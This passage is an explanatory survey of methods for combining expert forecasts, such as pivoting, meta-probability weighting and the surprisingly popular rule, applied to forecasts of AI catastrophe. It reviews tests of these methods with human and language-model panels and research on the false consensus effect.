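Respondents who project place others' forecasts too close to their own. If all respondents do this to the same degree, the mean meta-prediction moves towards the mean forecast and pivoting's correction shrinks. In the extreme case it disappears, leaving the ordinary average. The correction can change direction only if one side projects more than the other.

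### Small probabilities

The formula can produce a negative probability when forecasts are near zero. If the mean forecast is 1% and the mean meta-prediction is 3%, the minimal pivot is −1%. Rilling replaces such results with the nearest possible probability, which here is 0%. That would mean a catastrophe is impossible, even though no one on the panel may have believed that.

We can avoid the problem by working with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, which always gives a result between 0% and 100%. On this scale the minimal pivot squares the odds of the average forecast and divides by the odds of the average meta-prediction. A forecast of 1% and a meta-prediction of 3% then give 0.33%. The earlier pair, 10% and 7%, gives 14.1% instead of 13%.

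Log-odds also suit Bayes' rule, under which each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds and so adds to the log-odds. In the earlier example, three experts each started at 1%, made a separate discovery that multiplied the odds by ten, and reported 9%. If each assumes that the other two have learned nothing and will say 1%, the minimal pivot gives 17% on the ordinary scale and 50% on the log-odds scale. Both are below the right answer of 91%, but the log-odds result is much closer.

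The log-odds version is an adaptation that does not follow from Palley and Soll's model. Their model treats a probability as a frequency, like a coin's rate of heads, which people estimate from repeated trials. A one-off event is the special case with a single flip left to predict. That makes sense for coins, but no one has observed earlier trials of an AI catastrophe. An analyst who uses log-odds should also average the forecasts in log-odds, instead of averaging the probabilities and converting the result, because a few high forecasts can dominate an average of probabilities. The survey would then have to ask for a matching meta-prediction. Asking people to predict the median forecast is a simple way to do this, since the median is the same person's answer on either scale.

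Palley and Soll found that even with coins, the minimal pivot helped less when the true rate of heads was near 0% or 100%, and most when it was near 50%. They suggest that participants came in believing that coins are fair, which pulled both their forecasts and their meta-predictions towards 50%.

Another common correction, *extremising*, would be dangerous here. It pushes the average forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, by raising the odds to some power. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) relates the size of the push to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Other researchers use a fixed power, such as 2.5, which turns a forecast of 10% into 0.4%. The formula in effect treats 50% as everyone's starting point, so a forecast of 10% counts as evidence against the event. Pivoting uses the meta-predictions to find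 the starting point. If people expected an average of 7% and the actual average was 10%, the same 10% counts as evidence in favour.

### Giving some people more weight

Other methods leave the forecasts alone and change how much weight each person gets. To compare them, consider a panel of 100 people in which 80 forecast 2% and 20 forecast 42%, so that the mean is 10%. The 80 predict that the average forecast will be 6.5%. The 20 could predict 9%, which would show that they know they are outnumbered, or 29%, which would suggest that they are projecting their own view onto others. In the first case, the mean meta-prediction is 7%, so the minimal pivot raises the panel's forecast from 10% to 13%. In the second, the mean meta-prediction is 11%, so the minimal pivot lowers the forecast to 9%.

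This works only because the majority is somewhat aware of the minority. If the 80 in the majority had predicted 2%, the mean meta-prediction would have been 7.4% even with a projecting minority, and the minimal pivot would have been 12.6%. The believers in the secret society gained from the majority's ignorance in the same way.

In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) propose *meta-probability weighting*, which weights each forecast by its distance from the respondent's meta-prediction. The idea is that someone who has learned a lot should expect her forecast to differ from the average, while someone with no private evidence has no reason to.

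As with votes, a respondent whose own forecast is *q* predicts an average of *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *a* and *b* are now the average forecasts if the event will happen and if it won't. This prediction equals *q* only if *q* is the common prior, the probability everyone started from. The gap between the two grows steadily as *q* moves away from the prior, so it measures how far the respondent's private evidence has moved her. Martinie and colleagues rely on much the same assumptions as the voting rule, including a common prior and independent evidence. They claim only that people with better evidence will get more weight on average, not that the weighted forecast will beat the average forecast on every question.

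In the example, the majority's distance is 4.5 points. The minority's is 33 points if it predicts 9% and 13 points if it predicts 29%. The minority is 20% of the panel but gets 65% of the weight in the first case and 42% in the second, which gives weighted forecasts of 28% and 19%. Projection therefore reduces the minority's weight but still leaves it with about twice its share of the panel.

That second result comes from measuring distance in percentage points. Someone who forecasts 2% and expects an average of 6.5% puts the odds at less than a third of what she expects others to, yet the two figures are only 4.5 points apart. If we measure distance in log-odds instead, the minority gets 29% of the weight when it predicts 9% and 10% when it predicts 29%, so it gains in the first case and loses in the second, as the theory intends. Forecasts of AI catastrophe run from far below 1% to well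 above 20%, so measuring in percentage points would favour the worried camp almost automatically.

The method is vulnerable to cranks on either scale. A person who is certain of an odd theory and knows that nobody shares it has the greatest distance and so gets the most weight.

### Learning from errors about the group

The methods of Peker and of Palley and Satopää use information that meta-probability weighting ignores, namely whether people's predictions about the group were right.

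Peker's *surprising overshoot* method starts from the equations for pivoting. A respondent's meta-prediction is (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* × (own forecast), and the actual mean forecast is (1 − *w*)*s* + *wT*, where *T* is the truth. The two differ only in that the first has her own forecast in place of *T*. So if she overestimates the mean forecast, her own forecast must be too high, and if she underestimates it, too low.

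So the share of people who overestimate the group's average equals the share whose own forecasts are above the truth. If 30% overestimate it, we should choose the forecast that has 30% of the others above it. Because the method only counts people, a wildly wrong meta-prediction distorts the result no more than a slightly wrong one, and we don't need to know *w*.

With two tight camps, though, counting people gives erratic results. If our minority predicts an average of 9%, everyone has underestimated the actual average of 10%, and the method chooses 42%. If the minority instead predicts 11% or 29%, it has overestimated the average while the majority has underestimated it. The truth should then lie between 2% and 42%, and Peker's rule takes the lower end, 2%. Raising 20 people's predictions from 9% to 11% therefore moves the answer from 42% to 2%. Peker expects the method to work best in large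 groups whose forecasts are widely spread, but this panel has no forecasts between 2% and 42%, where the answer may lie.

Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, instead choose weights that bring the weighted average of the meta-predictions as close as possible to the actual average forecast. They then apply the same weights to the forecasts. The justification is again the pivoting model. Under that model, if the weighted average of the meta-predictions exactly equals the average forecast, the weighted average of the forecasts equals the truth.

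A simplified version of the method gives everyone in a camp the same weight and allows no negative weights. If the minority predicts 29%, giving it 16% of the weight makes the meta-prediction exactly 10%, and the weighted forecast is 8%. If the minority predicts 13%, it gets 54% of the weight, and the forecast is 24%. If it predicts 9%, even giving it all the weight leaves the meta-prediction just below 10%, so the forecast is 42%. The forecast changes less abruptly than under Peker's method, but it is still sensitive to the minority's prediction.

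In effect, Palley and Satopää reward people for understanding their group. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that how accurately someone predicts others' beliefs is a clue to how accurate she is in general. The clue is useful only if the evidence that improves her forecast also improves her meta-prediction. It always does in the pivoting model, but on AI risk, someone could predict the average well simply because she has read the published surveys.

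### Methods that end in a verdict

Some methods take probabilities but return a yes or no. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, aim to give better-informed forecasters more influence than the surprisingly popular rule does. Their method, which other researchers call "surprisingly confident", compares the average probability forecasters give with the average probability they predict others will give, and chooses "yes" if the first is higher. Someone who is sure of her answer and expects others to be unsure affects this comparison more than someone who is only just persuaded, whereas in a vote the two would count equally.

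In our example, if the minority predicts 9%, the method chooses "yes, there will be a catastrophe" because the average estimate of 10% is higher than the predicted 7%. It chooses this even though 80 of the 100 panellists put the chance at 2%. Like the voting rule, the method needs a large group whose combined evidence settles the question. For a catastrophe that may happen decades from now, we can infer from the comparison at most that private evidence has raised people's estimates.

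Chen and colleagues also choose between outcomes, but they first estimate what the average forecast would be under each. They plot each respondent's meta-prediction against her own forecast and fit a straight line. The line's value at 0% is what someone certain that there will be no catastrophe would predict, and they use it as the estimate of the average forecast if there is none. The value at 100% is the estimate if there is one. The method picks the outcome whose estimate is nearer to the actual average.

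If our minority predicts 9%, the two figures are 6.4% for "no catastrophe" and 12.6% for "catastrophe". The actual average of 10% is closer to 12.6%, so the method chooses "catastrophe". If the minority predicts 29%, the figures are 5.4% and 61.6%, so the method chooses "no catastrophe". With more than two outcomes, the method needs at least as many groups of respondents with clearly different beliefs as there are outcomes.

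Chen and colleagues prove that a large group can get the right answer even if its meta-predictions are systematically biased, as long as the average errors for the two outcomes add up to less than the distance between the two true averages. If those averages were 6.4% and 12.6%, the errors could total about six percentage points. But the proof assumes that a person's error about the group does not depend on her own forecast. It therefore does not cover projection, in which people with high forecasts guess too high and people with low forecasts guess too low. Projection makes the fitted line too steep and moves the two figures apart.

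Rare events also need more respondents, because when nearly everyone gives a low probability, the two averages lie close together and are hard to tell apart. With averages of 6.4% and 12.6%, Chen and colleagues' formula requires about 47,000 people to guarantee the right answer with 95% probability. The formula is very cautious, and far fewer people would often be enough, but a few dozen AI experts are much too small a group for any such guarantee.

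McCoy and Prelec's model, the most explicitly statistical of the methods, uses votes and predicted votes to calculate a probability for each answer. It estimates everything the analyst doesn't know: how likely "yes" was before anyone saw evidence, how common each kind of evidence is if "yes" is true or false, and how carelessly people vote and predict. A computer tries tens of thousands of combinations of these quantities and favours those that would have made the votes and predictions people actually gave likely. The probability of "yes" is the share of the favoured combinations in which "yes" is true.

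Because the model allows for careless answers, it can leave the answer uncertain when a small group's predictions are erratic, whereas the simple rule would still select one. A second version covers several questions at once and estimates each respondent's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question where an ordinary person has a 40% chance of seeing the evidence that points to the truth, someone at 0.5 has a 70% chance. This version could give more weight to a minority whose members did well on other questions. To apply it to AI catastrophe, however, someone would first have to choose a threshold for turning forecasts into votes and a set of questions for judging expertise.

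The table shows what most of these methods make of the same 100 forecasts.

| Method | Minority predicts 9% | Minority predicts 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 10% | 10% |
| Minimal pivot | 13% | 9% |
| Neutral pivot | 16% | 8% |
| Meta-probability weighting, in percentage points | 28% | 19% |
| Surprising overshoot | 42% | 2% |
| Palley and Satopää's weights (simplified) | 42% | 8% |
| Wilkening, Martinie and Howe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |
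| Chen and colleagues | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

Every method gives the minority more influence when the minority knows it is outnumbered. The methods differ widely in how much, because we don't know which experts know what, and each method makes a different assumption about it. A minority with unfounded views that knew how small it was would also put the panel in the first column.

### What further questions could add

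Recent theoretical work examines how much an organiser can learn without such assumptions. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* questions the usual explanation that averages fail because they count shared information too often. As the example of the three discoveries showed, an average gives shared evidence its full weight and private evidence too little. Tripling the weights of three forecasts to correct this would count the shared evidence three times. No fixed weights can get both kinds of evidence right, so the organiser has to find out which evidence is shared.

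*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that one extra question can sometimes make it possible to combine forecasts correctly. In its example, experts forecast the sum of several independent parts. Everybody knows one part, and each expert also knows one private part. Suppose the common part is 3 and three experts' private parts are 1, −2 and 4. Each expects the parts they don't know to be zero, so they forecast 4, 1 and 7. If we ask the first expert what the second will forecast, she answers 3, because the common part is all she knows of the second expert's evidence. Subtracting 3 from each forecast gives the private parts, and adding these to the common part gives the true total of 6, whereas the average of the forecasts is 4.

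Log-odds add up in the same way when pieces of evidence are independent, so the same method works for the three experts who each reported 9%. If one of them predicts that another will report 1%, we know that each forecast reflects a separate tenfold increase in the odds. Starting from 1% and applying all three increases gives 91%.

Real panels are more complicated because different pairs and trios of experts may share different evidence. Frongillo and colleagues allow every possible subset of the panel to have its own piece of evidence. They prove that as many questions as there are experts can still recover everything, if the questions can be as complicated as necessary. Some would be about what one expert expects a second to expect of a third, and so on. Ordinary meta-predictions go only one step beyond a person's own forecast, and with these the organiser of a large panel can be sure of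 recovering only a small part of what the average loses. Few people can follow even three steps of such reasoning, but a panel of 100 experts would need well over ten before the loss became negligible in every case.

The payments behind these results would also fail for extinction, because they depend on the outcome. In Frongillo and colleagues' scheme, the organiser pays each expert according to how well her answer matches other answers or the outcome, and every chain of payments has to end at the outcome. Peker likewise pays experts for their own forecasts once it is known whether the event happened. The method in Tang and Zhang's *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) doesn't use meta-predictions, but it requires knowing how each expert's forecasts vary across many cases, which a hospital might learn from years of patient records.

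*Tell Me Why*, a theoretical study from 2025, shows that a group combines its information more efficiently when members give their reasons than when they only exchange probabilities, because reasons reveal directly which evidence people share. The participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk exchanged reasons for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. If they had started from the same probabilities and differed only in their evidence, as nearly all of these methods assume, the exchange should have brought their estimates much closer together.

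## How well have these methods done where the answer is known?

Researchers have tested whether meta-predictions can pick out an informed minority by using questions with checkable answers, about state capitals, skin lesions, paintings, football games and elections. Recently they have also used panels of language models instead of people. The surprisingly popular rule has done best on facts that a few respondents knew and most got wrong. On future events, it has done about as well as a majority vote.

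### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies, and McCoy and Prelec describe the panels in more detail.

| Task | Panel | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | MIT class | 51 | 50 |
| State capitals | Princeton laboratory | 32 | 50 |
| State capitals | MIT laboratory | 33 | 50 |
| Trivia | Online workers | 39 | 80 |
| Skin lesions | Dermatologists | 25 | 80 |
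| Art prices | Art professionals | 20 | 90 |
| Art prices | MIT graduate students | 20 | 90 |

The capitals questions always named the state's most populous city, so they suited a method designed for cases where an obvious clue misleads people. The dermatologists judged from photographs whether lesions were benign or malignant, which biopsies had already established. In the art studies, respondents chose one of four price brackets for each twentieth-century work, and the researchers checked whether the choice fell on the right side of $30,000.

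The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions, but only 300 of these are different, because the same 50 capitals appear three times and the same 90 artworks twice. Different panels tend to share misconceptions, so the result is weaker evidence than 490 different questions would provide.

Three of the studies also recorded confidence. On those questions the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that last difference was not statistically significant. The article reports 290 questions with confidence ratings, but the three studies had only 210 in total, the figure McCoy and Prelec use.

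The rule cut the majority's errors by 48% on capitals but only 14% on trivia. In the trivia study, the average predicted vote lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. With predictions so close to 50%, the rule had few chances to correct the majority. Only the trivia panel came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so we can't tell whether the subject or the respondents made the predictions so uninformative.

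The art studies show how the rule can help when the true answer is an uncommon one. Thirty of the 90 works cost more than $30,000. Respondents knew that expensive works are rare, so they guessed low when unsure. The average art professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work in the high category, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same general caution again for each voter. Respondents also predicted few votes for high prices, so a high price needed only about 25% of the votes to be surprisingly popular.

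Studies of this size can easily miss a real advantage, so finding no difference is weak evidence against the rule. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, for whom the rule really is better than a majority vote. The rule's lead was statistically significant in only 40% of the simulated studies.

### What the predictions contribute

In the same data, the improvement over a majority vote depended on asking people to predict others' votes. McCoy and Prelec's statistical model, which turns votes and predicted votes into a probability for each answer, made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote across the 490 questions. When McCoy and Prelec ran the model on votes alone, its results were almost identical to the majority's. The median correlation between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people voting yes was 0.995. Adding respondents'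 confidence to the full model made little difference.

The Bayesian cultural consensus model did nearly as well without using predictions of others' beliefs. It is based on people's votes across many questions, treating those who often agree with the emerging consensus as more competent and giving them more weight. Its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with respondents' actual accuracy, compared with 0.79 for McCoy and Prelec's expertise estimates.

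But part of the consensus model's success came from learning how readily each person says yes. McCoy and Prelec reversed the coding of half the questions, so that a vote that Philadelphia is the capital was counted as a vote against the statement "Philadelphia is not the capital." The consensus model's performance then fell to about chance in two of the capitals studies and both art studies, while their own model was hardly affected. A method that judges people's competence by their agreement with others would also be a poor way to find a minority that is right.

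### Events that had not happened yet

A panel may include people who know the answers to questions about capitals, but nobody knows who will win next Sunday's football game, although some may have a better idea than others.

The first test on future events covered all 256 regular-season games of the National Football League in 2017–18. Each week the researchers paid 100 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate what percentage of the others would agree. The main analysis used only those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about football, an average of 18 people a week.

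The surprisingly popular rule picked 170 winners of NFL games, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people, which got 172.5 with ties counting as half. A majority vote of 94 media experts also got 172.5, though the rule did better than 69 of those experts individually. These figures come from Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*. In 2018 they had reported 174 winners for the rule, slightly more than a majority vote, but Marcellin Martinie, one of the inventors of meta-probability weighting, alerted them to a coding error.

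The surprisingly popular rule often overruled the majority, but with little net benefit. In 80 games, one method was right while the other was wrong or tied. The surprisingly popular answer was right in 41 of these games and the majority answer in 39.

Football may be a hard case because every fan knows which team is the favourite. People who back the underdog expect to be in a minority whether or not they have noticed something that others missed, so that expectation is little evidence of what they know. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of the panel picked the Browns and the group had expected 20%. The rule chose the Browns, but the Steelers won. When the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, 42% picked the Seahawks against an expected 34%. The rule chose the Seahawks, and they won. On a panel of 18, one vote is more than five percentage points, so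 a two-point difference between the actual and expected shares is very weak evidence.

Participants were also poor at the second question. Their estimates of agreement correlated with actual agreement at about 0.3, and the correlation was lower among people who knew nothing about football. With all 100 weekly participants included, the rule did much worse and finished in the middle of the range of individual media experts.

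In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) repeated the football test with students and added American elections and basketball. They published their analysis plans in advance. They tested knowledge with a quiz because people who call themselves experts may be mistaken. The table shows the number of correct forecasts, with each tie counted as half.

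| Panel | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, 216 games: all students | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| Football: top fifth on the quiz | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
| Elections, 110 races: all participants | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| Elections: self-described experts | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Elections: perfect score on the quiz | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| Basketball, 465 games: all participants | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

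The basketball participants came mostly from online forums for fans and gamblers. They averaged 12.6 out of 19 on a quiz where students and Mechanical Turk workers scored between three and four. The researchers therefore treated the whole group as experts, instead of analysing expert subgroups separately as they had planned.

Across the basketball panel and the two groups that scored best on the quizzes, the surprisingly popular rule got 534 of 791 forecasts right and the majority got 521.5. That is 4.6% fewer errors, a much smaller gain than in the 2017 studies. If we include everyone in the football and election studies instead of only the top scorers, the totals are almost equal, at 512 and 510. Among self-described election experts, the rule got six fewer races right than the majority. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive but note that the rule came first in each group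 with tested knowledge.

Besides knowledge, rewards may be part of the reason. In the basketball study, the researchers gave a weekly $10 gift card to the participant who best predicted the games and another to the one who best predicted the other participants' picks. They offered no such reward in the football and election studies, so the basketball fans may have taken the question about others' picks more seriously.

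In all three studies, statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat every group in the table. It combined opinion polls to predict 95 of the 110 elections correctly. In the 2017–18 football season, however, its forecasts got only 164.5 games right, fewer than the Mechanical Turk panel did under either rule. A good statistical model can do better than a panel with meta-predictions, but it needs plenty of past results or polls.

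### Rankings and probabilities

The surprisingly popular rule is harder to use when respondents have to rank several items. Four items can be in 24 different orders, and a full version of the method would ask each person to predict the percentage of votes for every order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore proposes collecting only part of each person's ranking and prediction, and combining the answers with a new rule. In a test with 720 people on Mechanical Turk, even a little information about predicted votes was enough to beat standard voting rules. Unlike the football games, these tasks had a correct order that a respondent could already know.

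There is less evidence for methods that work with probabilities, and much of it comes from the inventors of those methods. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe tested meta-probability weighting on 500 two-answer questions at five levels of difficulty. Their method beat the others they compared it with, but the version they tested also extremised the result. Extremising helps when a question has a plain right answer and a cautious group leans towards it, which isn't the case for AI catastrophe. They also found that their "surprisingly confident" rule was more accurate than the surprisingly popular rule on a set of 500 questions.

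Pivoting has a more modest record. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that Palley and Soll's four studies show "potential benefits" and that later work on shared information has brought "further mild improvements". Some of that evidence comes from the coin-flip experiments, where the experimenters controlled which information people had in common. Success there shows that people can follow the reasoning well enough for the correction to help, but the correction may still be the wrong size on a real panel.

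The review also describes a way to improve group forecasts without asking the second question. Researchers scored forecasters in historical data sets using five peer-prediction rules, which compare people's answers with one another instead of with the outcomes. They then combined only the forecasts of the top-scoring 10%. With all five rules, this slightly improved accuracy in many of the data sets. Some of the benefit of meta-predictions may therefore be available from the forecasts themselves, if the same people have answered many questions.

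### Panels of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions at low cost, so researchers can use them to test voting rules on a scale that would be impractical with people. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports the largest comparison. It used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families and tested all 16 possible panels of four with one model from each family. The panels chose the better of two chatbot answers in 56,380 cases, answered 109,820 four-option exam questions, and predicted in 11,785 cases whether a mother in India would listen to her next recorded health message.

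The researchers calculated the predictions of other models' answers instead of asking the models for them. Across the whole set of questions, they counted how often one model gave a certain answer when another gave the same or a different one. Models can't distort these predictions by projecting their own views, but an organiser can only calculate them by putting many similar questions to the same panel.

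The surprisingly popular rule beat a majority vote in 15 of the 16 panels on chatbot answers, no panels on exam questions and four panels on health messages. Most of the gains on chatbot answers were between one and three percentage points. The rule's worst loss was 13 points in a panel on health messages, where it was right 69.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 82.6% of the time.

*Beyond Majority Voting* gives a small example in which the rule fails. Two models are always right on yes-or-no questions, and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. Because the two accurate models always agree, each one's vote makes the other's predictable, which raises the predicted vote for the right answer to 2.33 out of four. It gets only two, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. Over all cases the rule is right 75% of the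 time, while a majority vote with ties broken at random is right 87.5% of the time. The theorem in the 2017 article doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a large group whose members all have the same chance of seeing good evidence.

The researchers got better results by estimating each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the models and weighting its vote by that estimate. The weighted vote beat a majority vote in nearly every panel, but it was still usually wrong on the hardest exam questions. The researchers selected 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four strongest models had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote got 17.2% of these right, and the weighted vote got 24.8%.

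In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the study concludes that the group "knows" the answers but that a vote can't extract them. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The gap between the majority vote and the best single model is better evidence that some models had knowledge the vote did not use.

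Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap among ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.21, but that made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The best voting rule also depended on whether most judges or a smaller group shared the same errors. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the rule before applying it to new questions.

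Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He trained two formulas for combining these probabilities on 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025. On 94 later questions, both formulas were more accurate than any single model and than the mean, the median and the other standard averages he tried. He did not ask the models to predict others' answers, so this shows what an organiser can achieve with past answers alone.

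Douven also found that using language models to test these methods can be misleading, because a model may have read about an event's outcome during training. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than the small ones, but the gap fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. A model that had read the outcome would look exactly like an informed minority, so a rule that sided with it would appear to produce good forecasts.

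### When overruling the majority helps

On a yes-or-no question, a rule that overrules the majority either corrects a mistake or makes one. It therefore helps only if the majority is wrong on more than half of the questions where the rule overrules it. This is hard to achieve when the majority is usually right. With the strongest models, a majority vote got 89% of the exam questions right, so overruling it at random would be wrong about nine times out of ten. The same majority was right about only 72% of the chatbot answers, which left more mistakes to correct. But a less accurate majority doesn't guarantee that the rule will help. On health messages, the rule did worse than the majority vote even in the panel where the majority was least accurate, at 65%.

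Someone on the panel must also know something that points clearly to the right answer. A respondent who remembers that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania is almost certain to be right about Philadelphia. Football had no equivalent, since even the best of the 94 media experts picked only about 180 of the 256 winners, or 70%. The experts had so little private knowledge for the rule to use that careless answers to the second question could easily hide it.

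Neither the number of respondents nor their expertise fully explains the results. The rule worked well with art panels of only 20 people each, but in the election study, which had at least 63 forecasts for every race, it got only one more race right than the majority did. In the 2017 studies the rule helped both art professionals and students who had never taken an art course. In the football and election studies it helped only people who had done well on a quiz, and only by a few forecasts. Expertise may matter more for forecasts because fewer people have useful evidence about the future, but the differences are too small to establish this.

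None of these tests resembles a forecast of human extinction, which would be a rare and distant event that experts disagree about. The election panel answered five days before the vote, and the sports panels answered at most about a week before the games. The nearest thing to a rare event in the 2017 studies was an expensive artwork, and a third of the artworks in the set were expensive. The dermatologists and art professionals disagreed among themselves, but the researchers could check each answer against a biopsy or a price.

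## When is it a mistake to assume that others agree with you?

These methods all depend on people's predictions of one another's answers, and those predictions usually lean towards the predictor's own view. This lean is partly sound reasoning and partly projection, and the projection can lead the surprisingly popular rule to the wrong answer.

### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Those who refused still got their course credit. After deciding, each student estimated what percentage of their peers would agree to wear the sign.

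| Sign | Students who agreed | Agreement predicted by those who agreed | Agreement predicted by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Both groups thought that most people would do as they had done. This is the *false consensus effect*, in which people who make a choice or hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. The effect doesn't require anyone to think they are in the majority. Ross and colleagues give the example of a man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows that few others would, but his estimate of how many is still higher than other people's.

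In another of their studies, 80 students described themselves on 34 points and guessed what share of other college students would give each answer. On 32 of the 34, students who gave a particular answer thought it was more common than the other students did. The gaps were largest for expectations about public affairs. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within ten years thought 63% of students expected the same, while those who didn't expect it thought 35% did.

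Vague questions make the false consensus effect larger. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports an experiment in which a general version of a question produced a larger effect than a specific version. People who chose differently also tended to interpret the options differently. Two experts who define "catastrophe" differently may each expect most colleagues to agree with them, because each assumes that the colleagues share their definition.

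### A sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people who show the false consensus effect need not be making a mistake. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) explains why with a bag of blue and red chips in unknown proportions. Someone who draws a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the number of blue chips than someone who draws a red one. If one chip were no reason to change an estimate, neither would the next one be, and we could learn nothing from a hundred thousand chips. A person's own choice is like the first chip, because it is some evidence of what others would choose.

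If every proportion is equally likely at first, and *k* of the first *n* chips are blue, the best estimate of the blue share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 67% after one blue chip and 33% after one red chip, so the two estimates should differ by 33 percentage points. The estimates of the students with the sandwich boards differed by only 29 points on average.

This comparison favors the students because it ignores what they already knew about their peers. For someone who has seen *n* other people choose, her own choice should make a difference of 1/(*n* + 3) to her estimate, or about 8 points after ten people and 4 points after twenty. But a gap of more than 33 points could be rational for someone who expected nearly all students to make the same choice and didn't know which. Without knowing what the students believed beforehand, we can't tell how much of their disagreement was a mistake.

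The surprisingly popular rule allows for a rational gap, such as the one between predictions of 78% and 66% in the two-world example.

Dawes also gives an example of who gains from this kind of reasoning. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions, and the same person is the odd one out both times. If they all ignore their own answers and guess that half the group said yes, each guess is wrong by 17 points. If they each guess that 56% of the group shares their answer, the two who agree are wrong by 11 points and the odd one out by 22. The average squared error falls by about a ninth. Using one's own view as evidence therefore helps the group on average but hurts people in a minority, who can't tell from their own answers that they are in one.

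### Separating inference from projection

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tried to measure only the unjustified part of the gap. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree. The test's manual gave the actual percentages.

If someone makes the best use of her own answers, her errors should on average be no higher for statements she accepts than for statements she rejects. If they are higher, she is giving her own answers too much weight. Most students did this, although the average correlation between their answers and their errors was a modest 0.16. Neither explaining the bias to them beforehand nor showing them the right percentage after every guess reduced it.

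Ignoring their own answers still would not have helped the students. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the actual percentages, and this fell to almost zero once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own views.

Students with unusual answers projected their answers onto others just as much as students with typical ones did, so they overestimated agreement with themselves the most. This result matters more for a panel with a dissenting minority.

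In a second experiment, students also learned how one other person, supposedly chosen at random, had responded to a statement. That response should have counted as much as their own. But the estimates differed by 21 points depending on the student's own response, and by less than 10 depending on the other person's.

In a third study, students read about the Stanford sandwich boards and then heard that one, then three, then twenty of the Stanford students had all agreed to wear the sign. After twenty, a reader's own choice should have shifted the estimate by only about four points. Yet readers who said they would have worn the sign still gave estimates 15 points higher than those who would have refused, down from 20 points higher at the start.

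Other participants estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. After seeing one blue chip, three quarters of them still guessed 50%, although the best estimate was 67%. People seem to ignore a single chip but not a single choice of their own. So statistical reasoning probably doesn't explain why two groups' predictions differ, even when they differ by about the right amount.

The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a more favourable result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001). They say people show a false consensus effect only if they give their own choice more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same population. In their experiment, groups of 16 people made simple choices, such as between money now and 10% more in a month. Half of the time, participants saw what four others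 had chosen before predicting the rest, and they earned money for accuracy. On average, they gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw.

In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) then tested what happens when people have to work out others' choices. They divided participants into groups of four and gave everyone €10. Each participant decided whether to hold a lottery, which cost every member of the group €2 and paid one of them €10. Each then predicted how many of twelve people in other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer. Some groups were told how many of their own members had chosen one. In other groups, members learned only their own payoffs, from which they could work out the number. For example, someone who had chosen a lottery and now had €16 must have paid for two lotteries and won one, so exactly one other member had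 chosen a lottery.

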